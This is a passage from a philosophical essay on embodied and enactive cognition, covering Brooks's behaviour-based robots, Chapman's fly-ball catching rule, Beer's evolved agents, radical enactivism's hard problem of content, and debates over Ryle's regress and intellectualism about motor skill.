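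A later robot, Herbert, wandered through the laboratory's offices and collected empty drink cans. Its modules coordinated their work largely by sensing the physical results of each other's actions. The module that found cans drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm, but it did not signal this to the arm. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. The hand also closed on a can that someone put straight into it, even though the robot had not gone through the earlier steps.

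According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018), Brooks showed only that robots could perform simple tasks without detailed internal knowledge of their surroundings. This still impressed other roboticists, because his robots moved quickly around obstacles while older kinds of robot were still computing their plans.

The robots did have representations, though. To correct a detour, Allen's exploring layer had to keep some record of where it was going. By Bechtel's standard, the sum of the sonar pushes was a representation too. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's later complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected explicit goals and the standard representations of artificial intelligence, but his robots could have "representations which are partial models of the world". So his work supports Dreyfus's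 attack on plans and stored descriptions better than it supports the claim that skilled action involves no representation.

Brooks expected to reach human intelligence by adding layers. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move about than to get from there to language and expert knowledge, so he inferred that the later steps must be fairly simple. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, replied in the same volume with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He agreed that a creature without concepts can do a surprising amount if its senses pick out the features its task depends on, but he denied that most human activity is like this.

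Kirsh's counterexamples are activities in which the present scene does not determine what to do next. People follow new recipes, take advice, guard against dangers they can't yet perceive, and predict what others will do. Kirsh also argued that concepts make learning easier. For example, someone who finds out that a parcel contains glass will carry and pack it differently and put nothing heavy on it. Without a concept that connects these situations, a creature would have to learn each response separately.

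Brooks's own laboratory soon produced evidence for part of this. Maja Matarić built a robot there called Toto that used a map to return to landmarks beyond the range of its sensors. The map suited Brooks's architecture because it was a network of active behaviours, one for each landmark, and needed no central planner to consult it. But it still recorded how places were connected.

### Where to run for a fly ball

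Like Brooks's robots, a person catching a high ball can do without prediction. The ball is in the air for a few seconds, and nothing marks the spot the fielder has to reach. One explanation is that the fielder estimates the ball's speed and direction and uses a mental model of its flight to predict where it will land. In *Catching a baseball* (1968), the physicist Seville Chapman described an easier way that doesn't require this prediction.

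Suppose that a ball leaves the bat with upward speed u and horizontal speed v, that there is no air resistance, and that the fielder is already standing where it will land. To keep things simple, measure heights from the fielder's eyes and let the ball start at that height. After t seconds its height is ut − ½gt². If the whole flight lasts T seconds, the ball is still v(T − t) away from the fielder horizontally. The *elevation angle*, α, is the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, and its tangent is the height divided by the horizontal distance:

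tan α = (ut − ½gt²) / v(T − t)

Gravity brings the ball back to its starting height when T = 2u/g, so u = ½gT. Putting this into the formula turns the height into ½gt(T − t). The factor (T − t) then cancels, which leaves

tan α = gt/(2v)

Since g and v do not change, the tangent of the angle rises at a constant rate, though the angle itself rises more and more slowly. If the fielder watched the ball through an upright sheet of glass, its image would climb the glass at a steady speed.

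In this example, a ball starts with a horizontal speed of 20 metres per second and an upward speed of 19.6, so it lands 80 metres away after four seconds. The table gives the tangent of the elevation angle for three fielders who stand still.

| Time after the hit | Height of the ball | Fielder at 70 m | Fielder at 80 m | Fielder at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14.7 m | 0.29 | 0.245 | 0.21 |
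| 2 seconds | 19.6 m | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 3 seconds | 14.7 m | 1.47 | 0.735 | 0.49 |

For the fielder at 80 metres, the tangent goes up by 0.245 every second. For the fielder at 70 metres, it rises faster and faster, and the ball will go overhead. For the fielder at 90 metres, it rises more and more slowly, and the ball will drop short. The rule for running is therefore to move back if the image is speeding up and forward if it is slowing down, and to keep adjusting so that it does neither.

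If the fielder at 90 metres follows the rule perfectly from the start, the tangent rises by about 0.218 a second and the fielder runs forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second. The fielder covers the ten metres to the landing point in four seconds, without needing to know how fast the ball is travelling or where it will come down.

The rule also works for balls that slow down in the air, although the derivation ignored air resistance. As long as the fielder can run fast enough to keep the tangent rising at a constant rate, it is still positive when the ball comes down to eye level. The tangent is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, so the distance must shrink to zero along with the height, which means the ball reaches the fielder.

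Even if Chapman's rule would work, people may not use it. With ordinary balls, a fielder who predicts the landing point runs in much the same way as one who follows the rule. To tell the two apart, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had people wear headsets and run about a large room to catch simulated balls in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009). On some trials, they altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight.

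They were testing Chapman's rule against two alternatives, that fielders predict where the ball will land and that they keep its image moving along a straight line. A fielder who has predicted the landing point should keep heading for where an ordinary ball would land. The straight-line rule ties the image's upward movement to its sideways movement, so a change in the ball's vertical motion should also affect how the fielder runs sideways. Under Chapman's rule, it should change only how the fielder runs forwards or back. The results agreed with Chapman's rule and conflicted with both alternatives.

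This is good evidence that fielders don't predict once, early on, where the ball will land and then run there. It is weaker evidence that they don't make a new prediction many times a second, since a fielder doing that would also change course when the ball moved unexpectedly.

Boris Belousov and colleagues made it even harder to tell whether catchers use rules or models in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016). They simulated a catcher with a model of the ball's flight, imperfect vision and delayed reactions, and calculated the best way for it to move. When the catcher could watch the ball for long enough, its best movements followed the four main rules previously proposed by other researchers, including Chapman's. In other conditions, it did better to rely on prediction. Which strategy worked better depended on how reliable the catcher's vision was and how long its reactions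 took compared with the ball's flight.

So an agent that uses a model can move exactly as though it were following Chapman's rule. But this does not show that human fielders have such a model. The researchers needed one to work out the best movements, whereas years of practice could have shaped a fielder to make those movements directly. Similarly, an engineer could use physics to explain why the castle built by Dennett's termites has a good shape, even though the termites know no physics.

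### One agent under two descriptions

In fly-ball experiments, researchers can observe the running but not most of what goes on inside the runner. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, avoided this problem by evolving simulated agents simple enough to examine completely. The agent in his *The dynamics of active categorical perception in an evolved model agent* (2003) slides left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Seven rays detect how far away an object is, and a network of fourteen artificial neurons connects them to the motors. Beer evolved the strengths of the connections rather than designing them. He started with random ones, kept the agents that did best, varied them slightly, and repeated this over many generations.

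The agent Beer analysed moves under the falling object, sweeps back and forth beneath it, and then either stays or slides away. Its movements change what its rays detect, which in turn changes how it moves. To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped the circle for a diamond, or the diamond for a circle, at different points in the fall. Early swaps changed what the agent did and late ones didn't, but it became committed gradually as it moved, not at a single instant.

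This agent seems to fit van Gelder's view. But Beer and Paul Williams, in *Information processing and dynamics in minimally cognitive agents* (2015), studied another agent that had to remember something. It sensed one object falling. After that object had gone, a second appeared, and the agent had to catch or avoid it depending on which of the two was larger.

Beer and Williams described this agent in two ways. In one, they followed the activity of its neurons as a path through a landscape of basins like Freeman's. As the second object falls, all the paths at first head for the same basin. Then the landscape changes so that one basin becomes two, and some paths lead to catching the object while others lead to avoiding it.

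The other description used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the first object could have any of eight equally likely sizes. A neuron whose activity always identified the size would carry three bits of information about it, while one whose activity showed only whether the object was among the four largest would carry one bit. By comparing many trials, Beer and Williams could trace which neurons carried information about the first object's size, and which of them still carried it after the object had gone.

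Both descriptions are correct, and each shows something the other leaves out. The landscape shows how the agent changes from one moment to the next in a single trial. The information measure shows how its inner states relate to the sizes of objects, but only across many trials, since a neuron's activity on one occasion can't be correlated with anything.

A representation must do more than carry information, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. This agent also uses the information. The lingering activity helps determine whether it catches the second object, and agents that used such activity well left more descendants, which is the kind of history Bechtel asks for. If an experimenter reset the activity between the two objects, the agent would presumably compare the second with the wrong size. The example undermines Dreyfus's use of Freeman, because a system that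 can be described in terms of basins can still contain representations.

Van Gelder also argued that because a governor works smoothly, any division of its activity into separate operations would be arbitrary. Work by Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) shows that this does not hold for every smooth system. They evolved agents to learn which of two smells meant edible food, and kept reversing the answer. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. The neurons' activity varied continuously, but it regularly passed through distinct regions after each smell and taste, and a diagram of a few separate states with arrows between them captured how an agent normally learned.

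### When the surroundings can replace a model

Watt's governor, the robot Allen and Chapman's fielder can all do without a model because their surroundings keep supplying what they need. The engine's speed acts on the governor's arms all the time, walls return echoes to Allen, and the ball stays in the fielder's view. Each can also make a small mistake and correct it before it does much harm. This method fails when corrections come too late. A driver can't learn how fast to take an icy bend by starting to skid and then adjusting. The driver can still manage without a model if there is an early sign, such as a shine on the road, and the driver has learned the right response to it from experience.

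Someone or something must also have fitted the system to its task. Watt chose the linkage, Brooks arranged the layers, and selection set the connection strengths in Beer's agents. Dreyfus says practice does the same for an expert. These examples make his account of absorbed action more credible, because they show that a well-fitted response can produce orderly, apparently purposeful behaviour without a plan or a picture of the goal. They do not show that such behaviour is possible without representations, which several of these systems seem to have.

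Miłkowski and colleagues think researchers should work out the mechanism behind each ability instead of asking whether cognition as a whole depends on the body and the surroundings or on what is in the head. The answer may change from one minute to the next in a single game. Once the ball is in the air, a fielder may need only to keep its image rising steadily. Before the pitch, when there is no ball in the air to watch, the same fielder moves a few steps to the left because this batter usually hits that way.

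## Radical enactivism: the argument that basic cognition has no content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued that basic cognition can go well or badly, but that nothing in it is true or false. Basic cognition includes perceiving, moving about and simple kinds of remembering, and on their view it accounts for most of what animals do and much of what people do. A steam-engine governor can fail in a similar way. When rust holds its arms too low, the engine runs too fast. Hutto and Myin would say only that the governor is working badly, not that its arms are wrong about the engine's speed.

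### Three kinds of enactivism

Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, distinguish three versions of enactivism. All three hold that perceiving is a way of guiding action and that cognition grows out of recurring patterns of sensing and moving.

*Autopoietic* enactivism, which Evan Thompson has developed, starts from the fact that a living thing continually makes and repairs itself. A bacterium needs sugar to do this, so sugar matters to it in a way that it can't matter to a stone, and autopoietic enactivists count the bacterium's search for sugar as a simple form of cognition. *Sensorimotor* enactivism, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed, is mainly about perception. The visible outline of a mug changes in regular ways as we walk round it, and on this view seeing the mug involves a practical grasp of those changes.

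Autopoietic and sensorimotor enactivists don't have to deny that representations exist. An autopoietic enactivist could accept that animals with brains have some, and a sensorimotor enactivist who explains sight by what the perceiver knows still has to say whether that knowledge represents anything. Radical enactivists deny that basic cognition has any content, but all three groups accept that people who talk and do arithmetic have thoughts with content.

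### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin use "content" in the usual sense, and Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014), in *Extensive enactivism*, likewise tie it to conditions of correctness. The *hard problem of content* is to explain how states with such conditions arise in nature without assuming content at the start. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only natural information is covariance, in which one state of affairs reliably goes with another.
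2. Covariance is not content.
3. No accepted natural process turns covariance into content in creatures without language.
4. So nobody has a naturalistic account of content in basic minds, and we should explain those minds without it.

The number of rings in a tree trunk, for example, covaries with the tree's age, but eighty rings do not represent the tree as being eighty years old.

The premises could be true and basic cognition could still have content, because something can exist before anyone can explain it. A review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* describes another option, which is to treat content as an irreducible but natural property of some physical systems. Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, cites Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert as proof that complex behaviour needs no inner representation of the world. Such a robot would be some reason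 to expect that animals can do without content too, but Brooks himself said that his robots could contain partial models.

Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, thinks the argument puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Scientists rely on measurements without first explaining what makes measurement objective. Psychologists can likewise use representations to explain behaviour and leave it to others to explain representation. This is a fair defence of the psychologists, provided that content contributes to their explanations, which Hutto and Myin deny in the case of basic cognition.

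Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Miłkowski points out that covariance is symmetric, whereas representation need not be. A tree's age and its rings covary with each other, but nobody thinks the age represents the rings. Covariance alone also cannot explain how a state could be false.

Miłkowski does reject the first premise, arguing that information can also consist in *structural similarity*, as when distances on a map match the distances between towns. Another kind, *control information*, is the difference a signal makes to what its receiver is ready to do. A lamp that shows whether a stereo is on has only two states, but it can affect many of its owner's later choices. A computer display has far more states but makes almost no difference to a blind person without a screen reader. However, Miłkowski grants that neither similarity nor control amounts to content on its own. Identifying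 more kinds of information therefore doesn't answer Hutto and Myin unless something can turn that information into content.

### Whether biological function can produce content

*Teleosemantics* is the attempt to explain content by biological function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood. Fred Dretske applied this idea to inner states. If a state of the visual system has the function of indicating what is in front of an animal, it keeps that function during a hallucination, when it is false. Miłkowski thinks Dretske solved the hard problem in principle in the 1980s, despite some faults in his theory, and that others, including Ruth Millikan, have solved it too.

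Hutto and Myin reply that selection can give a state the job of guiding an animal's responses to something, but not the job of representing how things are. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, concede that this objection could work against Dretske and Karen Neander, whose theories add function to correlation, but they think it doesn't apply to Millikan's theory. She starts from pairs of mechanisms that evolved to work together, one producing a signal and the other using it. A honeybee returning from a patch of flowers dances in the hive, and the bees that follow the dance fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on its movements. Their responses set a rule that pairs each possible dance with a place. The dance is true if there is food at that place, and false if there isn't. A confused bee could perform a true dance by accident, so truth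 here is not just reliable correlation.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that content can be based on either correlation or structural similarity. Roughly, a state has content if one of these relations explains how a system performs a task that evolution or learning has shaped it to perform. Suppose a state of a driver's brain rises and falls with the car's speed, and practice preserved the link from this state to the driver's foot because the link kept the car on the road. On Shea's account, the state would represent the speed, and would misrepresent it when an hour on the motorway had dulled the driver's sense of how fast the car was going.

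Hutto and Myin also take a more specific objection from Jerry Fodor. Suppose selection favoured frogs that snapped at flies. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the flies were also small dark moving things and food, so selection for snapping at flies was also selection for snapping at small dark moving things and at food. Selection therefore can't determine which of these a frog's visual system represents. Human beliefs do distinguish between such descriptions. A driver can believe that the car behind is a taxi without believing that it is a Toyota, even if it is both. Philosophers call this feature *intensionality*, and Hutto and Myin think that content requires it.

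Mann and Pain deny this. They say that a signal has content if it can be true or false, and that the frog's signal is true when the moving dot is a fly and false when it is a shadow. Intensionality matters for a separate puzzle about how someone can have different beliefs about one thing without realising that they are about the same thing. Millikan has a solution to that puzzle that doesn't rely on intensionality.

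They are right to separate the two issues, but some of the difficulty remains. A shadow is not a fly, but it may well count as a small dark moving thing, so whether the frog is wrong depends on which description we choose. Neander chooses the small dark moving thing. Millikan chooses food, because snapping helps the frog only if it brings in something the frog can digest. Since two leading defenders of teleosemantics disagree about the frog, there is not yet one obvious answer from biology.

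Mann and Pain discuss a similar example from John Haugeland. A species of bird avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds' detector also responds to red and green stripes, though butterflies with these stripes are generally edible. Haugeland held that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because responding to the stripes is part of how a normal detector works. But Millikan could say that the detector's signal means "poisonous" rather than "yellow". Every bird in the species would then be wrong about the striped butterflies, and the species' biology would explain why.

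### Directedness without content

Hutto and Myin accept that the frog is directed at the fly. They call this simple kind of directedness *Ur-intentionality* and explain it by the history of interaction between frogs and flies. Like other enactivists, they say that organisms are "set up to be set off" by certain things in their surroundings. This directedness belongs to the whole animal and shows in its behaviour, but does not involve describing anything.

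Myin and van den Herik (2020), in *A twofold tale of one mind*, extend this account to memory. If a dog once charged at an animal from behind a tree, the animal may partly relive the experience and shy away when it approaches the tree again. Nothing in the relived experience indicates when the charge happened. A person who can tell stories can also recall that it was the neighbour's dog, last Friday, after dinner. Only this second kind of remembering involves a claim that could be false.

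*Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* objects that if a creature whose cognition has no content can't take things to be one way rather than another, it is unclear how that cognition is directed at anything in particular. The history of frogs gives no more reason to say that their cognition is directed at flies than at specks. Hutto and Myin can reply that they don't need so exact a target, because they aren't trying to say when the frog is correct.

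Both sides agree about how the frog works, so Mann and Pain worry that the dispute is merely verbal. The blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?* likens Hutto and Myin's view, on which inner signs guide behaviour without meaning anything, to the syntactic theory of mind that Stephen Stich proposed in the early 1980s.

Myin and van den Herik think that being specific to something differs from specifying that something is the case. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The snake call is specific to snakes, just as wet soil is specific to rain, but on this view neither the call nor the soil specifies that anything is the case. If a monkey gives the snake call at a garden hose, we can say the call was false, but this doesn't help explain what the monkey did, because truth plays no role for the monkey.

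Millikan's supporters would disagree, because on her theory falsity explains failure. The other monkeys wasted their effort because the call signalled a snake and there wasn't one. A call's relation to snakes can help explain what happens even if no monkey considers whether the call is true. Myin and van den Herik seem to require that a creature be able to assess content before it can have any, and most of their opponents reject that requirement.

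### Whether the argument would also bar content from language

If no natural process can produce content, it is hard to see how people came to say true things. Hutto and Myin accept that people do say true things, and with good reason, since no one can consistently claim it is true that nothing is ever true.

Miłkowski accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages but repeatedly stressed that his definition did not work for natural ones. Nobody has a complete account of truth for English, but we can easily say what would make most simple sentences true. Vision scientists can also say what would make some simple perceptual states accurate. Miłkowski concludes that Hutto and Myin should accept content in both language and perception, or in neither.

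They answer that language brings social practices that basic minds lack. In Myin and van den Herik's example, adults correct a child who says that the cat is on the mat when the cat is beside it. They also teach the child not to lie and to question judgements. The child learns to talk about talking, and so to judge statements by more than whether they help with the task at hand. An alarm call succeeds if the monkeys escape, but a statement can be false even if everyone benefits from believing it.

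This explains how people come to care about truth, but it explains less well how any sentence came to have a truth condition. The adults who correct the child already mean something by "on the mat". At some point our ancestors must have moved from calls that were useful but neither true nor false to sentences that could be false. If ordinary learning and cooperation brought this about, as Myin and van den Herik believe, then natural processes can produce content. They would say that these processes produce content only by producing people who can ask, "Is that true?" But a state could be accurate before anyone could ask whether it was. Without an independent reason to rule this out, the third premise is not secure.

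### How the view differs from behaviourism

Radical enactivists share behaviourism's rejection of inner representations, at least for basic cognition, but they don't accept the rest of behaviourism. *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad* (Gonçalves, 2025) recounts how the behaviourists John Watson and B. F. Skinner confined psychology to observable patterns of stimulus and response and rejected all appeals to inner representations. Radical enactivists hold that even basic minds have experiences, and that how an animal responds depends on its history and on what it is already doing.

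Myin and van den Herik object to the view, which they find in many textbooks, that behaviour is either a rigid reflex or the product of inner representations. They think that behaviour can be flexible without content, and that relying on content would make it less flexible. A system that acted on stored descriptions would be unprepared for anything the descriptions left out, much as Dreyfus argued about Minsky's frames. In *A New, Better BET*, Hutto, Robertson and Kirchhoff (2018) argue similarly that the changes in body, face and behaviour that make up a basic emotion such as fear occur together, but need not follow instructions in the brain or form a fixed reflex.

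Schlicht and Starzak object that "set up to be set off" still suggests a rigid response, and that enactivists mostly say what the brain is not doing. A letter box and a litter bin may look much alike, and someone has to know about the postal system to see that only the letter box can be used to post a letter. Brain damage can leave people unable to see colour or movement while the rest of their vision still works, which suggests that the brain processes these features separately and has to combine them. The evidence is against enactivists if they mean that no such processing comes before perception. Their opponents can accept the weaker claim that perception feels direct.

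This evidence shows that seeing requires a lot of processing, but not that the processing involves content. Hutto and Myin could accept every stage that vision scientists describe and still deny that any stage represents anything, but they would then have to explain what the stages do. Schlicht and Starzak are right that representational theories currently explain this in more detail, especially when behaviour depends on something out of sight.

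### Whether the two kinds of mind leave a gap

Someone walking to the theatre has to keep their balance and avoid other people, which looks like basic cognition. They also intend to go to the theatre, and that intention has content. The philosopher Martin Weichold asked how a basic mind and a content-involving mind could work together during the same walk.

Myin and van den Herik reply that there is only one mind, and that "basic" and "content-involving" describe activities. A person can raise an arm because of an itch or to vote, and the vote has content because it belongs to a practice, not because the brain has an extra part. A designer who absent-mindedly doodles a chair represents nothing, but the same designer's sketch can be wrong if someone has asked what an Eames chair looks like. Similarly, a walk may be intentional because the person bought a ticket earlier or marked the date in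 a calendar.

This works well for votes and sketches, where other people and the occasion help to determine what someone is doing, but less well for the walk. Suppose two people bought tickets and marked their calendars, and are now walking down the same street. One is going to the theatre, while the other has forgotten the play and is going to the chemist's next door. Both did the earlier activities that Myin and van den Herik mention, so those activities can't show who is going where.

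An enactivist could point out that only one of the two would turn back on hearing that the play was cancelled. That seems right, but we would naturally explain this difference by what each intends. Davidson's question about which reason a person acted on arises here too, and we cannot answer it by listing earlier activities.

Danièle Moyal-Sharrock objects that if human thought developed gradually from animal behaviour, there can't be a difference in kind between them. Myin and van den Herik compare this development to a line with a kink, which changes direction without breaking. Builders can use the same stone and much the same methods for a house and a cathedral, but some activities are possible only in the cathedral. Similarly, people with language can build up knowledge over generations and argue about whether it is true, and other animals can't. So a gradual process can have a result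 that differs in kind from its starting point. But this doesn't show that content makes the difference. Perhaps other animals have content too, and people added the ability to discuss it.

### Whether enactivism replaces cognitivism

*Cognitivism* is the mainstream view that the mind works by processing representations. Hutto and Myin have spoken of a coming revolution against it, but some philosophers sympathetic to enactivism doubt it will happen. On Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, scientists abandon an established approach after it persistently fails to solve problems that they themselves think it should solve. Cognitive scientists are not in that position, because most of them are not troubled by the hard problem of content and they continue to find new questions and test answers.

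These philosophers illustrate the point with the false-belief test. A child watches one doll put a toy somewhere and leave. A second doll then moves the toy. When an experimenter asks where the first doll will look, children under four usually choose the new place, and older children choose the old one. Cognitivists infer that the older children have gained the ability to work out what others believe. Enactivists such as Shaun Gallagher say that even the younger children understand other people by interacting with them, and that the older ones have learned to give reasons for what people do. Each side can explain the result. On this modest view, enactivism is an attempt to fit the findings of several sciences into one picture, and its defenders don't need experiments that favour it over cognitivism.

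Gonçalves also thinks the two are compatible. He treats the content of brain states as a tool that scientists use to model the brain, not as a property of the states themselves. This would dissolve the hard problem, because nobody would need to find truth conditions in the brain. A neuroscientist could say that a driver's brain represents the car's speed without contradicting Hutto and Myin. But the driver's belief that there is diesel on the ramp would be true or false whether or not it was useful to scientists.

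## The case that propositional attitudes guide action after all

Even radical enactivists accept that people who can talk have beliefs with content, so they can agree that the driver who heard the radio report believes there is diesel on the ramp. They need not agree that beliefs guide people who act quickly, from practice, or without reflection. Intellectualists and defenders of common-sense psychology think beliefs guide these actions too. For decades most philosophers thought Gilbert Ryle had refuted the intellectualists.

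### Ryle's regress

Ryle's 1945 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) attacked the doctrine that people act intelligently only if they also perform an inner act of considering propositions. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly. He doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he thinks of it and can't see how to apply it. Further maxims about how to apply maxims won't help, because he would have to apply those too.

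The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing that something is the case.
3. To use the knowledge that something is the case, a person must contemplate it.
4. Contemplating is itself something that people do.

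Suppose a driver brakes. The first two premises imply that the driver uses the knowledge that, say, pressing this pedal slows the car. The third implies that the driver must contemplate that fact. But contemplating is also something the driver does, so it requires knowing how to contemplate. That is knowledge of a further fact, which the driver must also contemplate. This never ends, so the driver could never brake. Ryle avoided this conclusion by rejecting the second premise.

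Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the second premise in 2001. They argued that the first premise is true only of what people do intentionally. A clown who trips on purpose is using knowledge of how to trip, but someone who trips by accident isn't. With this restriction, the regress continues only if contemplating is intentional too. But a driver who sees a red light and brakes doesn't intentionally contemplate the fact that the light is red. If "contemplating" covers whatever goes on in this driver, it needn't be intentional, and the first premise doesn't apply to it. If it means a deliberate act, the third premise is false. Carl Ginet had similarly argued in 1975 that people leaving a room show they know that turning the knob opens the door just by turning it, without putting the fact into words.

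This answers the argument in the form above, but not the problem of the stupid chess player. *Against Intellectualism* suggests that a regress similar to Ryle's succeeds, though it doesn't defend Ryle's own. Brian Weatherson has proposed a regress that doesn't depend on intentional action. Remembering to check the blind spot before reversing is intelligent, even if the driver didn't intend to remember. Using the right fact at the right moment is likewise intelligent, whether or not it is intentional. If every intelligent performance has to draw on knowledge of a further fact, the regress starts again.

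Intellectualists therefore have to accept that people sometimes use the right piece of knowledge without relying on another piece to select it. The driver, for example, can slow down early because of a belief about diesel without also having a belief about how to use beliefs. Dreyfus reached much the same conclusion about relevance. But opponents of intellectualism have to accept something similar about know-how. Stanley replies that if using a fact always took further know-how, using know-how should too, and Ryle would face a regress of his own. Some scholars think Ryle wanted to show only that people can act on knowledge without contemplating it first.

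Intellectualists now usually say that knowledge is a state a person is in rather than an act of considering something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that appealing to such states begs the question against Ryle. That objection would be fair if intellectualists were using the states to prove him wrong, but to answer his regress argument they only need to describe a view that it doesn't refute.

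### What someone knows who knows how to swim

*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes Stanley and Williamson as saying that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle. On their view, she must also think of this way "under a practical mode of presentation".

Some intellectualists base part of their case on grammar. Someone who knows where the station is, or when the train leaves, knows a fact that answers a question, and it would be odd if "knows how" worked differently. Other intellectualists argue from intentional action. A person who cuts a wire at random and happens to defuse a bomb hasn't defused it intentionally, and the natural explanation is that they didn't know cutting the wire would work.

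Stanley and Williamson include the condition about a practical mode of presentation to handle an obvious counterexample. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and says, "That is a way you could swim too." The pupil correctly believes this but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in a practical way. This extends the familiar idea that someone can know that Peter Parker is Peter Parker without knowing that Peter Parker is Spider-Man, because the two names present the same man differently.

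John Koethe objected that this assumes what the theory was meant to explain. *Against intellectualism about skill* (Robertson and Hutto, 2023) develops his objection from a radical enactivist standpoint. If grasping a fact practically just means being disposed to swim properly when in water, the disposition explains the swimming and the fact adds nothing. If it means something more, intellectualists must explain how grasping the fact produces the disposition.

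Stanley later tried to do without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that "you could swim like that" may be true of what the pupil could do after training but false of what the pupil can do now, and that only someone who can swim like that now could know how to. Ephraim Glick replied with the case of Mary, a good swimmer who forgets how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim now, but she would still drown.

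Carlotta Pavese gives a more promising answer. She compares a practical way of grasping a task to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already carry out. A recipe works in a similar way. A beginner who cannot follow "make a white sauce" may be able to follow "melt the butter, stir in the flour, add the milk slowly", because they can already melt, stir and pour. Pavese still assumes ability, but only for the simplest steps, and every theorist has to assume that people can do some things without being told how. She identifies these practical instructions with the motor representations that scientists use to explain movement, including "chunks", which are sequences that a practised person performs as a unit.

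Robertson and Hutto reply that chunks are too rigid to explain how experts adapt to new situations. They cite Thompson and colleagues' finding that highly skilled video-game players form very few chunks and use a wider variety of action sequences than weaker players. They also argue that if motor representations guide the movement, the propositional knowledge seems redundant.

This last objection is strong against the view that propositional knowledge explains everything intelligent about a skilled performance, but weaker against the view that it explains some of it. Even if motor representations fully explain how the driver's foot eases off the pedal, they don't explain why it does so fifty metres earlier than usual on the one ramp the radio report mentioned.

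### What H.M. could learn

Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer defend a view of this divided kind in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013). They hold that a skill combines knowledge with *motor acuity*, the smoothness and consistency that movements gain with practice. A person uses knowledge to select an action and acuity to perform it precisely. Acuity may need no propositional knowledge, much as a person can get better at distinguishing the angles of faint lines without learning any facts about lines.

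The best-known evidence against this view comes from H.M., a patient whose surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to try to control his epilepsy. Afterwards he quickly forgot anything that happened to him. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, though each day he did not remember doing the task before. Neuroscientists concluded that the brain stores skills separately from facts. Many of them, and many philosophers, took this to support Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that.

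Stanley and Krakauer point out that H.M. received spoken instructions each day and couldn't have started without them. They also cite a study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose use nobody could guess by looking. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools again each day. Stanley and Krakauer say that we wouldn't call people skilled at tennis if they needed constant reminders of what a racket was and what the game was for. On their reading, H.M. kept his acuity but never acquired a skill.

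They also use an older test, which they find in Aristotle and Ryle. Skilled people can make mistakes on purpose, as a clown does when he trips, because their skill is under their control. Acuity is not under the same control. In an experiment by Krakauer and Pietro Mazzoni, healthy people adapted their movements to a distortion even though this interfered with what they were trying to do.

Stanley and Krakauer are right that H.M.'s case doesn't show that anyone can have a skill like tennis without knowing facts. But the case supports their own view less than they suggest. Some of what H.M. needed each morning was information about what the experimenter wanted. An expert pianist who walks into a laboratory also has to be told what to play, and this doesn't show that she lacks a skill. The instructions also can't explain why H.M. did better on the third day than on the first, since he needed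 them on both. Stanley and Krakauer agree that what improved was not knowledge, so they and their opponents disagree less about H.M. than about whether what improved counts as a skill.

Stanley and Krakauer argue most carefully for a very modest kind of knowledge, which is knowing what to do to start, such as that an archer can begin by fitting an arrow to the bow. Dreyfus could grant that archers know this. To disagree with him, Stanley and Krakauer need their further claim that experts go on using knowledge while they play, as when a tennis player sees where the opponent is standing and switches from a groundstroke to a drop shot. They offer little evidence for this claim. John Toner's *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport* (2014) supports them with evidence that elite athletes use facts about their sport when they correct a faulty movement in training and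 when they plan during their pre-performance routines. Dreyfus could accept this evidence, because neither activity happens during absorbed play.

Ellen Fridland objects that intellectualists cannot account for the control experts have over their movements. On her view, fine adjustment in the middle of an action is part of what makes it skilled. This is a problem for Stanley and Krakauer if motor acuity takes no more intelligence than better eyesight does. A violinist who presses slightly harder because the hall absorbs the sound is doing more than moving more consistently than she used to. Stanley and Krakauer could say that she knows the hall is dull and adjusts for that reason, but that explains only why she presses harder, not how she gets the pressure right.

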